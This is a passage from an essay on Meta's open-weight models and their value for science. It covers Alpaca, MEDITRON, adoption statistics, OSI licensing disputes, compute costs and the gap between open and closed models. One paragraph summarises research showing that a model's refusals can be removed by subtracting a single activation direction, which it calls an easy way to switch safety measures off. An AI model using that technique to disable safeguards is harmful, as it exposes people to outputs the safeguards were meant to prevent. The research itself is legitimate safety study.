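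The international model is called Project Tapestry, and LeCun started it with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a nonprofit. Each country, university or company trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and computers, then sends only the resulting weights to a central server. The server averages the weights and sends out an improved model for the next round. Contributors don't share their data, though the weights can reveal some of the training text. Tapestry would address the worry about diversity better than Llama does, because contributors would shape the base model itself. It would also free them from depending on one company's generosity, but they would have to supply the computing power and keep cooperating for years.

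### Three uses of Llama

Researchers at Stanford put the first LLaMA to use within weeks of its release. The original model only continued a text, so it might answer a question with more questions. In *Alpaca* (March 2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues trained the smallest version, with 7 billion weights, to follow instructions. They started from 175 examples written by people and had a closed OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's model without knowing which had written them. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and OpenAI's model won 89. The test was small and covered mostly short answers, but the result was remarkable for under $600.

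OpenAI sold fine-tuning of some older models at the time, but it kept the fine-tuned models on its own servers. With LLaMA, the Stanford group could choose its own training method and publish a recipe that anyone with the weights could repeat. The low price depended on Meta, which had spent about 82,000 GPU-hours training the base model, compared with 24 GPU-hours for the fine-tuning. It also depended on training examples from a closed OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms banned using its outputs to build competitors. Alpaca is therefore good evidence that open weights let a small group do new work, but the group still relied on large companies.

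Research on a model's internals depends more directly on access to the weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied how 13 open-weight chat models, five of them from the Llama family, refuse requests. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each model, taking the harmless ones from Alpaca's published data, and recorded the values inside the network. They then subtracted the average for one group from the average for the other to get a single pattern of values. Removing this pattern largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

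Nobody outside the developer could have run this experiment on a closed model. The experiment gave researchers a simple account of how a safety measure works and showed how fragile it is. It also gave everyone else an easy way to switch the measure off, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's hope for a minimum set of guardrails in every open model.

In medicine, *MEDITRON-70B* (Chen, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that a team at the Swiss university EPFL made by training Llama 2 further on about 48 billion tokens of medical papers and guidelines. On standard sets of medical exam questions, it beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and came within 5% of GPT-4. The medical text added only about 3% over a version of Llama 2 that the team fine-tuned without it, so most of the performance came from Meta's model. The team published the weights, which other hospitals and universities could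 then adapt. Answering exam questions is very different from treating patients, though, and the team advised against clinical use without much more testing.

All three projects support LeCun's claim that sharing lets more people do research. His claim that sharing also speeds up science as a whole is harder to test, because nobody can observe how research would have progressed in 2023 without LLaMA.

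### From Llama to Qwen

By 2026 researchers were more likely to choose a Chinese model than Meta's. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 that used a language model in the research itself, as a tool or as the subject. He separated papers that used one family of models, where researchers had to choose, from papers that used several, often to compare them. The table gives the percentage of papers in each group that used each family in the first half of 2026.

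| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI, closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba, China) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral (France) | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Llama's share had peaked at 12.0% of the one-family papers in 2025 and 58.7% of the others in 2024. It is still an important scientific tool. About 13,300 papers across both groups, or roughly three in ten, used it in those six months.

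Downloads changed in the same direction. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face by all kinds of users. For models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. The American figure probably understates American influence, because many people download compressed or adapted copies that others have uploaded. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). Llama still accounted for about 10% of the adapted models that people uploaded, although Meta had released little for a year.

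Chinese institutions had authors on about a quarter of the 2026 papers but accounted for 44% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023. After allowing for field and date, Dunivin estimated that among papers that used a single model family and had Chinese affiliations, 37.1% used a Chinese open model and 15.0% used another open model. Among single-family papers with no visible link to China, 9.2% used a Chinese open model and about twice as many, 18.5%, used another open model.

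Most of this counts against Meta's role, not against openness. Open-weight models had reached 44.0% of the one-family papers by 2026, and researchers could leave Llama for a better model without asking anyone. Dunivin warns against reading the rise as a turn toward open science, since people also choose a model for its price, performance and command of their language. That is fair, but LeCun's argument doesn't depend on scientists caring about openness. He told the United Nations that open models are in demand because they are cheaper and more secure. GPT's 44.2% share counts more against his argument, because it suggests that many scientists can do their work with a closed model.

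The figures also weaken his promise to the senators that sharing would help keep America ahead. They only partly support the comparison with the press, because Qwen makes up half of the open-weight choices in one-family papers. Longpre and colleagues see signs that Chinese developers may come to dominate open models as American ones once did. They also found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, so scientists are using more open weights while knowing less about what went into them.

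Alibaba could stop releasing its models, as Meta did after Llama 4. Laboratories would keep the versions they had but would need another source for new ones, and Meta's return matters most because it offers one. Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. He thinks the October releases roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models.

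## What licenses and computing power withhold

Researchers can use Meta's models without Meta's help, but they must accept the company's license terms and they don't get most of the resources used to build the models. Critics object to both limits. They are mostly right about the licenses, but their argument about computing power applies better to who controls AI than to who can do research with it.

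### Llama and the Open Source Definition

The OSI's case against Llama rests on two of the ten points in its definition of open-source software. According to *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), point 5 forbids licenses to discriminate against any person or group, and point 6 forbids them to restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field. The OSI set these rules because it wants as many kinds of people as possible to be able to contribute and doesn't want businesses excluded.

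Llama's terms break point 5 twice. The threshold of 700 million users singles out a few large companies, and another term excludes residents of the EU's 27 countries. Under the OSI's notes on a similar case, American export controls, a license may warn people that such laws exist but may not build the restrictions into its own terms. By the same logic, Meta could have warned Europeans about the AI Act and left the decision to them.

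The newer Llama licenses exclude people in the EU only from the multimodal models, so Llama 4 was the only generation entirely off limits to Europeans. The Open Source Initiative overstates the restriction when it writes, in its second post on Llama, that these licenses exclude anyone in the EU from using the model.

Meta's use policy breaks point 6 of the Open Source Definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for, and that Linux ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets because its license didn't restrict how people used it. Meta's policy bans uses involving critical infrastructure and controlled substances, and the OSI thinks both areas could include very beneficial work. A pharmacologist studying opioids, for example, would have to work out whether the policy covers her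 project. The OSI also objects to the requirement to follow the law, since laws conflict and some are unjust. This is its weakest objection, because people have to follow the law whatever the license says.

Someone can approve of a ban on military use and still accept that a license containing it isn't open source. The OSI takes roughly this view of Meta's commercial limits. It doesn't question Meta's wish to restrict competitors, and it was "pleased" that Meta was lowering barriers to powerful AI, but it objects to the open-source label. Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, felt much the same about the Llama models. "We love them, we celebrate them, we cherish them," he said, but they "are just not open source", quoted in The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists*.

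Calling a model open source also has legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork. For that reason, Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, told ITPro in *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* that misusing the term had become a problem for society. The European Commission partly addressed this in July 2025 with guidelines that deny the exemption to models whose licenses set a user threshold.

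The European exclusion does academics the most damage, since it leaves a university in Lyon with no license for Llama 4. Before Llama 3.1, the ban on distillation also hurt small laboratories. The use policy affects a few fields, and the user threshold affects only firms the size of Google or Apple. Critics usually raise these restrictions in almost the opposite order.

### What the AI definition asks about data

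Llama would not have qualified as open source under the newer Open Source AI Definition even with a different license. In version 1.0, the Open Source Initiative requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

Developers don't always have to publish the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides data into four classes. Developers must share data that anyone may legally copy and pass on. They must say where to get data that is public but not theirs to share, and data that others can buy. They must describe data they can't share, such as patient records, closely enough for a hospital to assemble a matching set from its own patients. The OSI allows the last exception because otherwise open-source AI could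 hardly exist in medicine. Some critics think it lets developers hide too much.

Meta doesn't come close to this standard for Llama. It describes Llama 4's training data as a mix of sources, which is too general for anyone to rebuild the model, and it hasn't released the full training code. When volunteers tried out the definition on existing models, Llama 2 failed, along with models from Microsoft, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. The five that passed included Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and Ai2's OLMo. The OSI says these results came from a trial and aren't certifications.

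A Meta spokesperson said there was no single definition of open-source AI and that earlier ones didn't capture the complexity of current models, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). The Decoder reported that Meta also argues that developers should be able to choose among degrees of openness because large models cost so much, and that no state-of-the-art model meets the OSI's standard.

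This reply has some merit. The OSI wrote a separate definition for AI because it agreed that models differ from ordinary software, and Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) also find that classifying AI as simply open or closed works poorly. But the argument supports Meta only on data. A clause that excludes Europeans or large competitors would have the same effect in a software license, and neural networks don't require one.

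Tech Monitor reported that Meta has cited safety as its reason for restricting access to the training data. The risk of lawsuits is probably at least as important. Authors sued Meta in 2023 for training Llama on pirated copies of their books, and a full list of sources would make such cases easier to bring.

### The terms for Muse

Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 license meets all ten points of the software definition, so the OSI's complaints about restrictions on users and fields of use don't apply, but the objection about data remains. *Muse Glimmer: Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, gives Glimmer 44 on its index of openness. Glimmer scores higher than Llama 4 Maverick because of its license and because Meta disclosed more about its methods. It ties with the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

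Glimmer, the model to which Meta gave its most generous terms, suits universities fairly well though small, since many of them can comfortably handle a model of about its size, 30 billion weights. A bigger drawback is that it isn't the best model of its size. Artificial Analysis gave it 35 for overall ability, compared with 38 for Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B. When Glimmer didn't have the right answer on a test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong one 82% of the time instead of declining to answer. Qwen did so 49% of the time.

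Muse Spark Open is a much stronger model with a more restrictive license. The license requires larger hosting companies to make a separate agreement, which is stricter than the terms on comparable earlier Chinese models. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a lightly modified version of the very permissive MIT license. The only added condition was that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. Z.ai released GLM-5 under the standard MIT license, which doesn't restrict hosting. Either company could change its terms for newer models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, as Meta did with almost every Llama.

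Hosting terms affect academics indirectly, because fewer hosts would mean less competition and higher prices. That hasn't happened so far. Meta named seven platforms that offered the model on the day of its release.

### The argument from computing power

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the more fundamental criticism in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024. They accept that people can inspect open models to some extent, reuse them and build on them. But a model is only one part of an AI system, which also needs data, human labor, software tools and enormous computing power, and a few companies control most of these.

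Those companies keep that control when they give away a model. A start-up that builds on Llama still has to rent chips, often from one of the same few firms, and reach customers through their platforms. Meta can also adopt any improvements that outsiders publish. The three conclude that openness alone does not disperse power in AI, and that talk of openness can even help large firms by persuading governments to leave them alone.

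For Llama 2, Meta paid people to compare more than a million pairs of answers and say which was better, then used their judgments to train the model's behavior. It released the model's weights but not the comparisons.

Computing power is easier to put in numbers. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B reports 30.84 million GPU-hours of training. A university with a good cluster might have 64 of the same GPUs. Running day and night, they would supply about 560,000 GPU-hours a year, so the same training run would take 55 years. The table shows the same calculation for three other training runs. Olmo 3 is a more recent model from Ai2, and Alpaca is Stanford's fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B.

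| Training run | GPU-hours | Time on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 55 years |
| Olmo 3 32B | about 1.4 million | 2.5 years |
| LLaMA 7B | about 82,000 | 53 days |
| Alpaca (fine-tuning only) | 24 | 23 minutes |

The two smaller runs used an older chip, so they would be even quicker on the kind that Meta used for Llama 3.1.

At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Ai2 assumed in its own accounts, the Llama run would cost about $62 million. Meta planned capital spending of up to $145 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). At that pace, it would spend $62 million in under four hours. Much of the money goes on buildings and on chips that serve Meta's users, so the total isn't a research budget, but it is about sixteen times the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation.

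### What it takes to run and adapt a model

Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, but the largest open models still need a lot of memory. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, which take up 408 gigabytes when each is stored in four bits (half a byte). The most powerful graphics cards for home computers have about 32 gigabytes of memory.

Meta suggests using two of Apple's Mac Studio computers, each with an M5 Ultra chip and up to 512 gigabytes of memory. One could just about hold the four-bit weights, with around 100 gigabytes left for the text the model is processing and everything else, and a second adds more room. Apple charged $9,499 in 2025 for an earlier Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes, so two would cost about $19,000 at that price, and memory has become more expensive since then. A laboratory could afford that, but few individuals could, although Meta talks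 about people running advanced models at home.

Speed is the other limit. The model uses 42 billion of its weights for each token, so the computer must read 21 gigabytes of memory each time. The M5 Ultra reads 1.2 terabytes a second, so one machine answering one person can produce at most about 57 tokens a second. That is fast enough for a conversation but slow for an experiment that needs a million long answers.

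Fine-tuning the whole model is even harder. The usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, because the computer has to track how every weight is changing. For Muse Spark Open this comes to 13 terabytes, but a cluster of 64 chips with 80 gigabytes each has only about five.

Researchers have found a way around much of this. In *QLoRA* (2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues stored each of a model's weights in four bits, left them unchanged and trained only a small set of extra weights. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. An eight-GPU server has 640 gigabytes, which should be enough to adapt Muse Spark Open with a similar method. Renting one costs about $2,700 a week at $2 per GPU-hour. The method changes the model less thoroughly than full fine-tuning, which matters for some purposes.

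Someone who needs only the model's answers can pay a hosting company instead of buying special hardware. Aleinikov (2026), in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*, puts the cost at $0.84 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with about $2 for the two Chinese models. But a hosted open model usually gives a scientist little more than a closed one does. The main difference is that another company can offer the same model if the host closes or raises its prices.

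Publicly funded computers can fill part of the gap. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project based at Northeastern University with money from the National Science Foundation, runs large open models and lets researchers record and change the values inside them over the internet. It has offered Llama 3.1 405B, which was possible only because Meta released the weights. A graduate student with a laptop could therefore experiment on a model that her university couldn't have run.

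The objection about computing power is right that Meta keeps control over its models, but only partly right about research. Meta can decide what the next model will be like, when it will appear and whether anyone else gets it, and downloading the last one gives nobody a say in those decisions. Scientists who study training itself do lose out, but most scientists don't want to train a model from scratch, just as most biologists don't want to build their own microscopes.

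### What a fully open model adds

For those scientists, a fully open model is more useful than a stronger one with secret data. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, with up to 32 billion weights. It also published the roughly six trillion tokens of training text, the code, and copies of the weights from different stages of training. A researcher can see when the model picked up an ability, change the data, and repeat part of the training. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training text that match the model's answer word for word.

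A puzzle from 2025 illustrates the value of this. Developers often improve a model's mathematics by rewarding it for correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded one of Alibaba's Qwen models at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

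The training may have brought out a useful habit Qwen already had, or Qwen may have memorized the test questions from its earlier training data. Outsiders had the weights but not the data, so they could only look for indirect signs. Ai2 then searched Olmo 3's training data for test questions, removed them, and ran the experiment on that model. Random rewards didn't help. This doesn't prove that Qwen had memorized the test, but it shows that a model trained on data without the test questions need not improve with random rewards. Scientists now use Qwen more than any other open model family, so it is a serious problem that they can't check its training data directly.

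Fully open models still take money to build. Training the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia together promised Ai2 $152 million in cash and equipment to build open models for science. Widder, Whittaker and West could fairly point out that even the most open of the well-known American laboratories relies on a large company for its chips.

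### How far open models trail closed ones

Free access to a model is worth less if the model is out of date, but open-weight models now lag the best models by a fairly short time. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag was about three months on average. In July 2026 the strongest open model in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) was GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the company's index of overall ability, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. That nine-point gap was significant but not huge, since Meta's own closed models had gained eight points in the previous three months.

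By the fall, the best open model was close to the top of the rankings. On October 23, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth among all models and expected it to lead the open-weight models. Five days later, Google's closed model Gemini 4 Carbon took first place.

Meta is further back. In mid-October Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the index, while GLM-5.3 had 45 and Kimi K3 had 44, according to Aleinikov. (Artificial Analysis has made its index harder since the summer, so these scores can't be compared with July's.) Both Chinese models were already two or three months old. Muse Spark Open was, however, well ahead of other American open models. On the day it came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) still listed Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the American leader, with 26. Meta's release therefore cut the American deficit from 19 points to 6, more than the halving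 Lambert estimated, but Kimi K3.1 Pro widened it again a week later.

A few months' delay hardly matters to a historian who uses a model to sort letters, but it matters much more to a researcher studying whether the newest systems deceive their users or help with hacking, because she cannot yet inspect the models causing concern.

Price used to be a strong reason to choose open models but is now a weaker one. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Meta's small closed model costs $0.14 per task. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.60 and scores three points lower, and GLM-5.3-Flash costs $0.58 and scores eight points lower. A laboratory that only wants cheap answers may now do best with a closed model from Meta.
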